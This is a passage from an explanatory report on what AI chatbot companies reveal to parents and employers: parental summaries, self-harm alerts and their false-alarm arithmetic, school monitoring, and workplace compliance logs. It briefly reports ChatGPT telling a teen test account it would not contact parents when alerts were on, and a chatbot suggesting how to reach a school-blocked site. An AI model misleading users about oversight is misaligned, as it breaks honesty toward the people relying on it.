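Each parent tended to want the same kind of access in every scenario, but parents differed from one another depending on their child's age and personality. Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often, while parents of older ones tended to prefer alerts. The age pattern is only suggestive, since each of the four age groups had just four to eight parents. If it holds, a company could reasonably set the level of detail by age and let families adjust it, instead of guessing from each conversation how much a parent wants to see.

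The chatbot's replies worried many of the parents. Thirteen thought a reply missed what the child meant, seven feared its emotional effect, and five objected that it gave a child new ideas. For example, when a child asked how to reach a website the school had blocked, the chatbot suggested waiting until the child got home. A topic list built from the child's questions would not show parents these replies.

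Parents may not need their own child's conversations to judge a chatbot's replies. They can ask it the same questions themselves or rely on outside testers. Testers tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026. Such tests are less informative about long conversations, where a reply may depend on weeks of earlier messages.

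None of the 12 exchanges in the interviews resembles a teenager's quiet remark about skipping meals, and that gap matters for the 15-year-old. Most of the exchanges concern mischief, danger or cruelty, and the researchers deliberately left health conditions out of the invented children's profiles. A parent who wants to hear about a fire in the bedroom may feel differently about hearing something their child said in confidence. The researchers also interviewed no children, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

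Driscoll and colleagues observe that parents commonly put broad access ahead of the child's privacy, but they propose privacy as the default. A parent who wanted more access would have to declare a purpose and accept a time limit. Parent and child would record who sees what, when, why and for how long in an agreement they could revise. If the chatbot detected worrying behavior, it would alert the parent and suggest a brief talk with the child. The parent could then get more access if necessary, with the child's knowledge, and access would return to the minimum once the worry had passed.

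This proposal makes families write down what contextual integrity calls a transmission principle, which most products leave vague. Nobody has yet tested the proposal with families. Its weak point is that the parent can decide the worry has not passed, so an expiry date enforced by the software would protect the child better than a promise. The researchers also suggest that a chatbot could mediate between parent and child, but that would involve the company in a family argument about its own product.

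### What parents miss

Parents can only ask for summaries of things they think to look for. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared 1,628 Reddit posts from 2023 to 2026 about young people's use of AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for company, role-play or emotional support. Of these posts, 1,489 came from two forums for teenagers and 139 from six forums for parents. A language model labeled the posts, and the researchers checked its labels against human labels on a sample of 100.

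| What the post mentions | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or advice, as a use | 31% | 19% |
| Emotional support, as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Romantic or sexual chat, as a use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content, as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence, as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can notice. A child who chats until three in the morning is visibly tired, so parents bring up dependence nearly as often as teenagers do. Sexual messages stand out when a parent reads the chat log. A conversation about a fight with a friend has no visible effect outside the chat and looks ordinary in the log, so parents overlook it.

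The explanation is plausible, but disapproval may account for part of the gap. Parents mentioned emotional support as a use in 19% of their posts and as a benefit in only 5%, so some of them evidently knew about it and saw nothing good in it. Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, a survey of 1,458 US teenagers and their parents in autumn 2025, also found disapproval. Only 18% of the parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, the only use on the list that a majority rejected. Some parents also didn't know that their teenager used chatbots at all, since 64% of teenagers said they did but only 51% of parents said their teenager did.

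The Reddit figures need some caution. Parents usually post after a discovery or a crisis, which inflates the share of posts about risks. Many of their posts concern young children, and the two sets of posts come from different families. The 5% is seven posts out of 139, and the model's labels for this benefit agreed only moderately with the human ones. Still, if the true figure were much above 10%, a sample of this size would be unlikely to give 5% by chance, so the difference between the forums is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

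### Whether a summary should reveal emotional support

A summary could easily alert parents to conversations they would miss when skimming the log. It could be a topic list with an entry for emotional health, or a narrative that mentions the fight with a friend.

The main reason to give parents a summary is to help them notice when a child depends on a chatbot. Some teenagers in the Reddit sample relied on a chatbot through mental health crises, and one asked during an outage how to hold back thoughts of suicide. A parent who had known about that reliance might have found the teenager better help. An alert might miss it, because a child can come to depend on a chatbot over months without writing any single message that would trigger an alert.

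For most teenagers, though, the reasons for confidentiality are stronger. Emotional conversations contain the facts a teenager is most likely to want to disclose in their own time. One poster began to question their sexual orientation during a role-play with a chatbot. Others described loneliness or trouble at home. When the trouble is with a parent, the summary would go to the person the teenager was complaining about.

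How the parent is likely to react also matters. Restriction was the most common strategy in the parents' posts, at 39%, and it typically followed a discovery. Few parents approve of emotional support from a chatbot, so many who learned their child was getting it would probably take the chatbot away. That might be a relief for a teenager with other people to talk to, but one teenager wrote of having no family to confide in and being able to turn only to ChatGPT.

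Berkane and colleagues warn against reading their results as a case for closer monitoring. They conclude that parents should learn about a child's use of the chatbot for emotional support by talking with the child, and that parents need these conversations to judge whether removing the chatbot would do more harm than good. This advice is sensible for families who already talk, but less helpful for withdrawn children, who are the most likely to depend on the chatbot.

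Two less intrusive measures would help. The first is to tell all parents that teenagers commonly use chatbots for emotional support, which would inform the many who don't realize it without revealing whether their own child does so. The second is to report how much time a child spends with a chatbot. If a weekly total like Character.AI's showed that a child averaged three hours a night, the parent could ask about it. The parent couldn't tell from the total whether the child was lonely or had a large homework project, but the child could explain without handing over the conversations.

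### A parent's authority and a child's claim to privacy

The disagreement about emotional support depends partly on what entitles a parent to know anything. One view is that parents are entitled to whatever information they think useful, because they are responsible for their child's safety and can't protect the child from dangers they don't know about. Some of the parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed thought safety should override privacy, and others found constant access intrusive but still necessary.

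This view sets no limit on what a parent may see, because almost any fact about a 17-year-old might be useful to a worried parent, including everything in a diary. If the authority comes from the duty to protect, it should extend only as far as protection requires and shrink as the child becomes able to handle more alone. A few of the interviewed parents reasoned this way and expected to reduce monitoring over time, so that an older child could seek help with something sensitive without fearing that a parent would read it.

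A third position is that children have a claim to privacy whether or not it benefits their development. A 15-year-old who confides in a chatbot has an interest in choosing who learns of it, just as an adult would, and a parent who secretly reads the conversation wrongs the child even if nothing bad follows. For teenagers, this position differs little in practice from the second, but it supports telling the child about monitoring even when secrecy would work better.

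International law combines the second and third positions. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) protects children from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy and correspondence. It also requires states to respect parents' right and duty to guide a child in keeping with the child's "evolving capacities". Neither right overrides the other, and the treaty sets no age at which a parent must stop looking at a child's correspondence.

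In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied the children's rights treaty it monitors to the digital environment in its general comment No. 25. The committee accepts that parents may monitor a child's digital activity but says the monitoring should be proportionate and fit the child's evolving capacities. It warns that careless safety monitoring can keep a child from contacting a helpline or searching for sensitive information. That warning applies directly to a 15-year-old who wonders whether a question about food will appear on a parent's phone.

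The committee also wants children to be able to use online counseling services without a parent's consent. This applies less strongly to a general-purpose chatbot, which has no professional training or duty of care, even if a child uses it for counseling. Neither document directly binds companies or parents. The Convention places obligations on states, and the United States, where Meta and Character.AI are based, has signed it but never ratified it. A designer can still apply the committee's standard of proportionality by considering whether a less intrusive summary would serve the parent's purpose equally well.

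### Choosing the detail by age and purpose

The defaults below apply that standard to the products and evidence above. The ages are approximate, and a family may have good reason to treat one child differently from another.

| Age | What the parent sees by default | What a specific worry can add |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | The whole conversation, ideally while using the chatbot together | Nothing further |
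| 9–12 | Alerts, and a broad topic list that parent and child look at together | The relevant conversations, for a limited time |
| 13–15 | Alerts about serious danger | Total time, or the relevant conversations for a limited time |
| 16–17 | Alerts about serious danger | Total time, with the teenager's agreement; conversations only in an emergency |

Young children get the least privacy because they have the most trouble understanding the replies. Eight of the interviewed parents worried that a reply did not suit the child's stage of development, and only someone who sees the reply can notice that and explain it. Using the chatbot together is better than reading a transcript later because it involves no secrecy and the parent can correct a misunderstanding at once.

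Between 9 and 12, children start to have private concerns but still need help with what they find. A list as broad as Meta's reveals little, and looking at it together lets the child explain an entry before the parent draws the wrong conclusion. The list is a poor safety tool at any age, so parents have to rely on alerts for safety, but alerts can fail too. The Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts when its testers explicitly discussed self-harm on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent.

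From age 13, parents should no longer see the topic list by default. It would reveal that a teenager had asked, or tried to ask, about relationships or faith, and it would not distinguish an essay on depression from a crisis. If a parent and teenager both find the list useful for starting conversations, they could turn it on, provided the teenager can turn it off without the parent's approval.

The table omits narrative summaries because they reveal nearly as much as a transcript, and the parent has to trust a model's reading of the child's tone, which may be wrong. A parent with a strong enough reason to learn what a child wrote should read the child's actual words along with the AI's replies.

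The parent's purpose can also justify showing less than the default for the child's age. A parent who worries about late nights needs only the total time, and one who distrusts the chatbot's answers can test it without involving the child. Full conversations are appropriate when something specific has happened, such as an episode of self-harm or contact with a dangerous adult. Even then, the parent should open only the conversations from the relevant weeks, and should tell the child beforehand unless the delay would be dangerous. Access should then expire automatically, because a frightened parent will struggle to decide that the danger is over.

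## When to alert a parent

With alerts, the company promises the teenager that nothing they write will reach a parent unless a stated danger appears, and it promises the parent a message if one does. Most parents in the interview study wanted alerts, so the hard part is deciding which dangers count and detecting them reliably.

### The clinician's version of the promise

Therapists make teenagers a similar promise. They normally explain at the start that they will keep what a patient tells them confidential unless somebody is in serious danger. In some cases the law requires them to act on that danger. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police. Lawyers call this the duty to protect.

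Therapists treat danger to the patient in much the same way. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), Yu, Cao and colleagues interviewed parents and developmental psychology specialists about teenagers' chats with AI characters. One specialist thought that if a teenager brings up suicide, the company should report it, as a counselor would. Another pointed out that clinicians distinguish vague negative feelings from specific plans.

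A chatbot company is less able to make that distinction. A therapist who hears an alarming remark can ask what the patient meant, but a company's reviewer can only read the finished conversation. The chatbot could ask, but it might not. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares ChatGPT before and after August 18, 2026, when its developer, OpenAI, announced safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to crisis messages contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint, but only 13% did afterwards.

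The therapist also explains the exception to the patient. ChatGPT told the user of one test account, registered to a 16-year-old, that it wouldn't contact their parents, even though the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were on. A teenager who believed this would have confided in ChatGPT thinking their parents wouldn't be contacted, which OpenAI had not promised.

### ChatGPT's safety notifications

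In ChatGPT, a parent can get alerts about a teenager only after the two link their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. Linking turns on the alerts, which OpenAI calls safety notifications, but they may not work for the first few hours.

Software looks for signs of danger in the teenager's conversations. If it finds any, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing parental controls* (2025). The reviewers may alert the parent to a serious self-harm concern or, since September 10, 2026, to behavior that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern. OpenAI may also alert the parent if it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations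 about acts of violence, and it may review those cases differently.

The parent gets an email, text message or push notification with a brief description of the type of concern and, where available, advice on finding help. The alert includes no part of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff cannot supply a transcript. In one alert that the Institute's testers received, OpenAI reported detecting a prompt that might be related to suicide or self-harm. The alert did not give the time of the conversation, so the parent could not tell whether the child had written the message ten minutes or two days earlier.

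Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts. If the teenager does it, OpenAI tells the parent, so a teenager who unlinks for privacy will probably have to explain why. The notice also protects teenagers in crisis, who could otherwise turn off the alerts without anyone knowing. Teenagers still have more freedom to leave than on Character.AI, where a parent must confirm the end of the weekly reports.

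### Who receives the alert

Adults who use ChatGPT can choose who is alerted through an optional feature that OpenAI launched in May 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If software detects that the user may be discussing suicide in a way that signals a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then read the conversation and decide whether to send the contact a short message, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour.

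According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI does not send the conversation to a reviewer or alert the contact unless the user has received the warning. The adult therefore knows that information may go first to reviewers and then to the contact. OpenAI's help page on parental controls describes no such warning for teenagers.

Meta first launched its alerts about suicide and self-harm in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and promised them to supervising parents worldwide by the end of 2026. An AI system looks for references to either, including subtle ones, and Meta says people check every flagged chat before an alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent.

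| | ChatGPT, for teenagers | Trusted Contact, for adults | Meta AI, for teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The linked parent or guardian | One adult chosen by the user | A parent who supervises the teenager on Instagram |
| Danger | Self-harm; disordered eating; deactivation over violence | Suicide | Suicide or self-harm |
| Human review first | Yes, though deactivations may differ | Yes | Yes |
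| Warning to the user when a chat is flagged | None described | Yes, before the review | None described |

A parent is responsible for the child and can take them to a doctor, which is a good reason to alert a parent instead of a contact the teenager picks. But a parent can be the danger. One of the Institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and her scripted messages included a warning that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A therapist who suspects abuse reports it to the authorities, not to the suspected parent. A company could let a teenager name a second adult in advance, and have its reviewers alert that person or a child protection service instead when the conversation suggests that the parent is dangerous.

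### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 teenagers use a chatbot and 100 of them are in crisis. A detector with 90% recall flags 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 teenagers. Its precision, the share of flagged teenagers who are actually in crisis, is 90 ÷ (90 + 999), or about 8%. If the company alerted parents based on these flags alone, about 11 out of 12 alerts would be false.

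Now suppose that human reviewers keep 95% of the real cases and reject 95% of the false ones.

| | Teenagers in crisis | Teenagers not in crisis | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,900 | |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Alert sent after review | about 86 | about 50 | 63% |

The review spares about 950 families a false alarm but misses four or five real cases. It also requires reviewers to read the private chats of 999 teenagers who were in no danger. Most of those teenagers would never know, unless the company warned them as it warns adults. Under contextual integrity, the reviewer's reading is itself a flow of information, even if the reviewer tells nobody.

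At these rates, reviewers would also have to read almost 11,000 conversations for every million teenagers. One child safety expert quoted in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* doubted that OpenAI had hired enough people to do this thoroughly, and asked how many chats the company flags and how long each review takes. Without such figures, outsiders can't calculate the real precision.

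Meta's rule for ambiguous cases catches more crises but produces more false alarms. If its reviewers kept 99% of the real cases but rejected only 70% of the false ones, they would send alerts about 89 teenagers in crisis and 300 who were not, for a precision of 23%. Compared with the stricter reviewers, they would catch between three and four more crises and send 250 more false alarms, or about 70 for each extra crisis.

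Suppose *p* is the probability that a flagged teenager is in danger, *B* is the benefit of alerting the parent to a real danger, and *H* is the harm of a false alarm. An alert then does more good than harm on average when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or *p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*). If preventing one suicide attempt outweighs the harm of 70 awkward conversations caused by false alarms, the company should send an alert whenever the probability of danger is above about 1.4%. Both companies seem to reason this way. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would rather act and sometimes be wrong than stay silent.

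The formula doesn't account for alerts about real crises that fail to prevent harm. Because of them, *B* is smaller than the value of a life saved, and *B* may be negative if the parent is violent. The formula also leaves out the possibility that teenagers will stop confiding in the chatbot after false alarms, which would leave fewer real cases for the detector to find. These problems don't rule out a low threshold, but they make it harder to justify than one would expect from the number of lives at stake.

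### False alarms in schools

The best measured false alarm figures come from schools. Thousands of US school districts use software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025), Lurye reported an Associated Press analysis of records from the Lawrence, Kansas, school district. Over ten months, the monitoring company Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, which puts precision at a little over one-third.

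Lawrence Public Schools said that Gaggle used trained safety experts as well as AI. Even with this human review, district staff were soon overwhelmed. Less than two months after the software arrived in November 2023, the superintendent acknowledged that they had been unprepared, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*.

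More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One former student said Gaggle had flagged her because a friend's college essay she was editing contained the words "mental health". The 15-year-old's essay on depression could easily cause the same mistake.

The Lawrence figures don't apply directly to chatbots. Gaggle looked for drug use, bullying and threats as well as self-harm, and it searched files and emails, where a sentence often has little context. A detector that reads a whole conversation may do better. Officials may also have dismissed some alerts too quickly. Even so, the figures suggest it was optimistic to assume that the invented reviewers would reject 95% of false cases.

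Even a low false alarm rate can add up over time. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of teenagers each month, with independent errors from month to month, it would wrongly flag about 11% of them at least once in a year. In Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of students were the subject of a Gaggle alert between October 2023 and October 2024, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation carried by Value the Markets. Some of those alerts were justified, so the 10% is not a false alarm rate, but both figures show that seemingly rare alerts can reach a large share of families.

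Some false alarms do serious harm. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whom police arrested and strip-searched, by her mother's account, over an offensive joke in a school chat. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. Some of those students may have been in real danger, but a lawyer told Lurye that many children remember such hospitalizations as traumatic. The American Academy of Pediatrics says that an alert about identity-related online activity can force an LGBTQ+ student to come out to a caregiver. These cases matter for chatbots because Meta is building a way to call emergency services about users at imminent risk of suicide, and OpenAI was considering the same in 2025.

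There is some evidence that alerts help. Lawrence officials say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compares 65 counties where schools kept using a suicide-alert product with 1,236 others. Suicide rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average was 26.4% lower in the counties with the product. The comparison adjusts for population and region, but schools that kept the product may also have done more to prevent suicide in other ways. It therefore supports further trials of alerts more than any particular threshold.

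The students in Lawrence sued the district over the monitoring. The district dropped Gaggle, but Smith reported in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that it had switched to another company's software, which does the same kind of monitoring.

### A test of missed alerts

School records show how many alerts were false, but not how many dangers the software missed. Counting the misses requires knowing beforehand which conversations describe a danger, so the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, wrote the conversations itself.

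The testers received no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts. These were free accounts with no history, and the testers linked each to a parent's account before sending the first message. They played four invented girls: a suicidal 14-year-old, a 13-year-old who cut herself, and a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit statements, including a request for a plan to end the girl's life.

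The testers did receive four alerts during longer tests, in which they sent hundreds of prompts about many mental health conditions over several weeks.

| | Before the August 2026 launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours and three days after the first crisis message | Within the hour of testing on the topic |

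That is one alert for every 360 prompts, or for every 198 that warranted a crisis resource. These ratios make the system look worse than it is, because many of the prompts concerned conditions such as psychosis or mania, which OpenAI had never promised to report, and no parent would want 251 alerts about one child. A more useful measure is whether a parent hears about a new danger in time. By that measure, the system failed completely on the new accounts. It did better on the older ones after the launch than before it, though four alerts are too few to establish a trend.

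The Institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of any one message. If so, a teenager who has spent months using ChatGPT only for homework might disclose a crisis for the first time without triggering an alert.

Chance could also explain the results. Suppose every crisis message had a 1-in-198 chance of producing an alert, whatever the account. If testers had sent 20 such messages from each of 12 new accounts (the real number may differ), there would still be about a 30% chance of no alerts. The test is therefore better evidence that ChatGPT often misses explicit statements than that it relies on history.

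OpenAI disputes the findings. It told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes a representative who said the company uses that time to check the parent's identity, so that it doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong adult. OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once that period ends. It also objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched.

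The delay after linking is reasonable and explains why some of the accounts produced no alerts. But the Institute checked its records and found that others had been linked for more than three hours. The objection about timing is reasonable for eating disorders, since those alerts started partway through the testing, but weak for suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI's alerts had covered since 2025. Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on the original controls and called them a good starting point, so it did not start out hostile to the system. The Institute receives some funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says they have no control over its findings.

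*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test, also found gaps. ChatGPT sent occasional alerts about physical harm, pornography and some health questions, but none about fraud, hate speech, malware or privacy violations. The lack of fraud alerts is consistent with OpenAI promising alerts only for the dangers it lists, but the pornography alerts are not, because OpenAI does not list pornography as a trigger.

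### Single events and patterns

Some experts would partly approve if ChatGPT does rely on history. Yu and colleagues held 26 interviews, including 21 in the main study with eight parents and 13 specialists in developmental psychology. Participants read real Character.AI conversations that young people had donated. The parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk as soon as one worrying element appeared, such as a mention of suicide or flirting. The specialists looked at whether such elements recurred, intensified or lasted.

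The two groups also disagreed about when to involve parents. One parent wanted a text message immediately if her child wrote anything suicidal, and others also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying or disturbing characters. The specialists mostly wanted to limit alerts to crises such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. They feared that broader monitoring would damage trust, and some doubted that every parent would react helpfully. One suggested that after a passing remark, the chatbot should first offer a hotline and involve parents only if a pattern developed.

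The specialists know more about adolescents in distress, but the parents will bear the consequences of a missed alert. The study is also small and includes no interviews with teenagers. It is mainly useful for showing that the two groups disagree about what counts as evidence of danger, as well as how much privacy a teenager should have.

Waiting for a pattern can sharply reduce false alarms. Suppose the hypothetical detector from earlier had to flag a teenager in two separate weeks before anyone acted. If its errors in the two weeks were independent, it would flag 81 of the 100 teenagers in crisis and only about 10 of the others, for a precision of 89% without any human review. But the errors would not be independent, since a teenager writing a novel about self-harm would trigger the detector every week. The delay is a greater problem, because a teenager who is suicidal now may die before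 the second flag.

An alert system that reads one message at a time has the opposite weakness, because it could miss a risk that a teenager reveals gradually. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) starts from the concern that a chatbot may respond safely to one direct question but miss the same risk when a teenager reveals it indirectly or gradually. It tests the replies of 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations, not alerts to parents.

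A system therefore needs two tests. An explicit statement of intent or a plan should go to a reviewer at once, even on a new account, while vaguer signs should count only if they recur. Ortutay (2026) reported a similar use of repeated signs at Instagram, which would tell supervising parents if a teenager repeatedly searched for terms associated with suicide or self-harm. Tracking patterns further reduces the teenager's privacy because the company has to keep a running record of their mental health. The company should delete old signs after a few weeks and use the record for nothing else.

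### The condition for the 15-year-old

Under these two tests, a single remark about skipping meals would not trigger an alert. The chatbot should ask about it, as a school nurse would, and suggest an adult to talk to. If the teenager repeatedly mentions skipping meals over several weeks, or describes fainting or making themselves vomit, a reviewer should look at the conversation.

The teenager also needs to know this rule in advance. When Engadget asked OpenAI which conversations about eating disorders would lead to an alert, the company said only that any sign of possible "serious self-harm" could. A teenager can't predict from that answer whether a question about calories would alert a parent. Publishing a few examples of conversations that would and wouldn't lead to an alert would make the rule clearer, though it would also help a teenager who wanted to avoid detection.

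If the reviewer decides to alert the parent, the company should tell the teenager first, as it does for adults, unless the warning would be dangerous. This gives the teenager a chance to speak to the parent before the alert arrives. It may also lead some teenagers to hide what they are doing, so the alert should follow soon after.

The wording of the alert needs more care than OpenAI has given it. The eating-disorder alert in the Institute's test told the parent that the child had discussed behaviors that "may be associated with disordered eating". That wording suggests a diagnosis but omits what the child wrote. A parent could not tell whether the child had asked a question for an essay or had been vomiting twice a day. Parents and specialists interviewed by Yu and colleagues wanted alerts to give context and advice on how to respond, but not a raw transcript. For the 15-year-old, the alert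 could read, "Over the past three weeks, your child has mentioned skipping meals several times, most recently last night." This reveals slightly more than OpenAI's alert, but only about the danger that justified breaking the teenager's confidence.

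## What to show an employer

A parent usually has to ask a company for information about a child's conversations, but an employer often controls the account that holds its employees' conversations. The makers of workplace assistants store what employees type and sell tools for searching it. An employer therefore has to decide which tools to turn on and who in the company may use them.

### What employers can obtain now

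Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, has the widest reach. It covers Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, and Microsoft says it also covers ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise, the versions that OpenAI and Anthropic sell to organizations.

Usage counts reveal the least. Microsoft reports each Copilot Chat user's number of prompts, number of active days and date of last use, and hides names by default. Microsoft's audit log reveals more. It automatically records who used Copilot, when and in which application, and which files Copilot opened to answer. The log identifies messages by number, but the file names can hint at what an employee asked. For example, if an employee asks about medical leave, the log may show that Copilot opened the leave policy.

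Copilot also copies prompts and replies to a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. Deleting a chat does not immediately remove it from that folder. In an example from Microsoft, a company keeps messages for 30 days. If an employee deletes one on day 10, investigators can still find it until shortly after day 30. A legal hold can preserve it longer.

Purview can flag prompts as well as store them. Microsoft offers ready-made policies for detecting "risky" and "unethical" use of AI, covering problems such as data leaks, harassment and threats. According to a Microsoft privacy guide, this kind of monitoring stays off until an administrator chooses which employees and warning signs to include.

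Once Purview has flagged someone, an AI agent can rank the alert and summarize it. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents* describes how the agent combines data movements and communication patterns with facts such as employment status and role changes. These summaries are now reaching more people. Microsoft planned to add them to Defender, its general security product, between August and December 2026, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Insider Risk Management triage agent summaries available in Microsoft Defender*. Companies that already run the agent and share its alerts with Defender get the summaries there automatically.

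OpenAI keeps ChatGPT Enterprise's compliance logs for 30 days, but a company can keep them longer by downloading them continuously. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* explains that only a workspace owner, a more senior role than administrator, can grant access to the messages. The logs include chats that employees have locked with a PIN.

Claude Enterprise has a similar interface, which stays off until the company's primary owner turns it on. Ordinary administrators can't see the settings page, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. The interface provides full transcripts and, separately, an activity log without any message text. Anthropic keeps the log for six years. If an employee deletes a chat, the company can no longer retrieve its text, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. Even when the interface is off, the primary owner can obtain conversations through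 a data export, as Anthropic tells employees in *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*

| What the employer can obtain | On by default? | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot usage counts | Yes, without names | Administrators with access to usage reports |
| Copilot audit log | Yes, for most organizations | Staff with access to audit records |
| Copilot prompts and replies | Yes, in the hidden folder | Compliance staff with search rights |
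| Copilot prompts flagged for risk or misconduct | No | Analysts and investigators, at first without names |
| AI summaries of insider-risk alerts | Only if the company runs the agent | Risk analysts and, increasingly, other security analysts |
| ChatGPT Enterprise conversations | Logged, but access needs a special key | Whoever the workspace owner authorizes |
| Claude Enterprise activity log | No | Holders of a key from an owner or administrator |
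| Claude Enterprise conversations | Export yes, compliance interface no | The primary owner, and holders of a key from an owner |

Job titles don't reliably show who can read the text. In the classic version of Purview's AI dashboard, which Microsoft has since replaced, even a global administrator needed an additional content-viewer role to open prompts and replies. None of these products gives line managers access simply because they are managers, but the software can't control who reads a transcript after someone exports it.

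Since May 2026, a Microsoft feature that is on by default has let risk analysts read flagged prompts without seeing the employee's name (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft Purview*, an article on the German news site heise online, compared this to a square circle, because authorized analysts can also restore the name. That objection is not decisive, because a company sometimes needs the name. The text of the prompt is a bigger problem. A draft grievance about a dispute with a particular manager will identify its writer to many colleagues, even under a pseudonym.

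### The employer's case and the employee's reply

Employers have good reasons to want some of this information. They pay for the assistant and control the account. If they lose data that clients entrusted to them, they may owe those clients an explanation and compensation. Some employers must also keep records by law, and OpenAI markets its compliance tools to customers in finance, healthcare, legal services and government that have logging and audit requirements. Employees can use a personal account instead, as OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* advises for anything they want to keep outside the organization's control.

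These reasons justify less than they seem to, because neither a duty to keep records nor a duty to review communications requires anyone to send a manager an account of what an employee asked. A company can meet the first duty by storing conversations in an archive that almost nobody opens. The second applies to some financial firms, which must review only staff communications related to their business.

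Employees can reply that a general assistant invites personal use, because it answers any question in the same window and many questions people ask at work are partly personal. For example, it makes sense to ask the company's assistant about the company's medical leave policy, but the question hints at the employee's health.

A personal account also gives an employee less privacy from an employer than OpenAI's advice suggests. A company can block switching between work and personal accounts in ChatGPT. On a company computer, Purview can capture what someone types into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek if the company has set a policy to collect it. If an employee opened an account with a work email address, the company may later take over managing it and gain access to the data already in it.

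The employer's case is therefore strong for the client list and weak for the rest of the conversation. A company that doesn't want employees discussing personal matters with its assistant can restrict it to particular tasks. If the assistant will discuss anything, the company should expect employees to use it for personal matters too.

### Two summaries of one conversation

The employee in the running example drafted a grievance, asked how medical leave works, and pasted in a client list in one chat window. Each piece of information belongs to a different setting and has its own proper recipient.

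| Part of the conversation | Setting | Who may learn of it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client list | The company's duties to its clients | The security team | The company has told staff that client data triggers alerts |
| Medical leave | The employee's health and employment terms | The personnel staff who handle leave | The employee applies for leave |
| Grievance | The grievance procedure | Whoever handles grievances | The employee files it |

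The security team should receive something like this:

> At 10:42 today, user 2340 pasted about 180 client names, with email addresses and account numbers, into the company's AI assistant. There is no sign that the list has left the company's account. Could you please check whether company rules allow this and, if not, delete the pasted data?

It should not receive this:

> J. Novak shared confidential client records with an AI tool. Novak has also asked about medical leave and is drafting a grievance against a manager. The timing suggests that Novak is resentful and may be preparing to leave. The risk is high.

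The first sentence of the second summary is accurate, but everything in it except the part about client records is leakage. The second sentence is a guess. Novak may have pasted the list to alphabetize it, but a security analyst who reads about resentment will look for theft. The first summary also keeps the incident in proportion by specifying where the data went. A client list in an assistant that the company has approved and signed a contract for is usually a smaller problem than the same list in a personal account.

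The summary would be misleading if it left out anything in the conversation that changed what the paste meant. If the employee had written "I want to take these clients to my next job", the security team would need that sentence. The summary should include whatever bears on the client list and leave out anything that only helps explain the employee's mood.

An existing product could produce something close to the second summary. Microsoft lets companies instruct its agent in plain language, and gives the example of telling it to focus on people who shared confidential designs outside the company after a resignation notice. That instruction is defensible because the employer already knows about the resignation and the designs have left the company. But the agent also considers "recent HR signals", which is a broad phrase, so a company using the agent should check that these signals do not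 include complaints or requests for leave.

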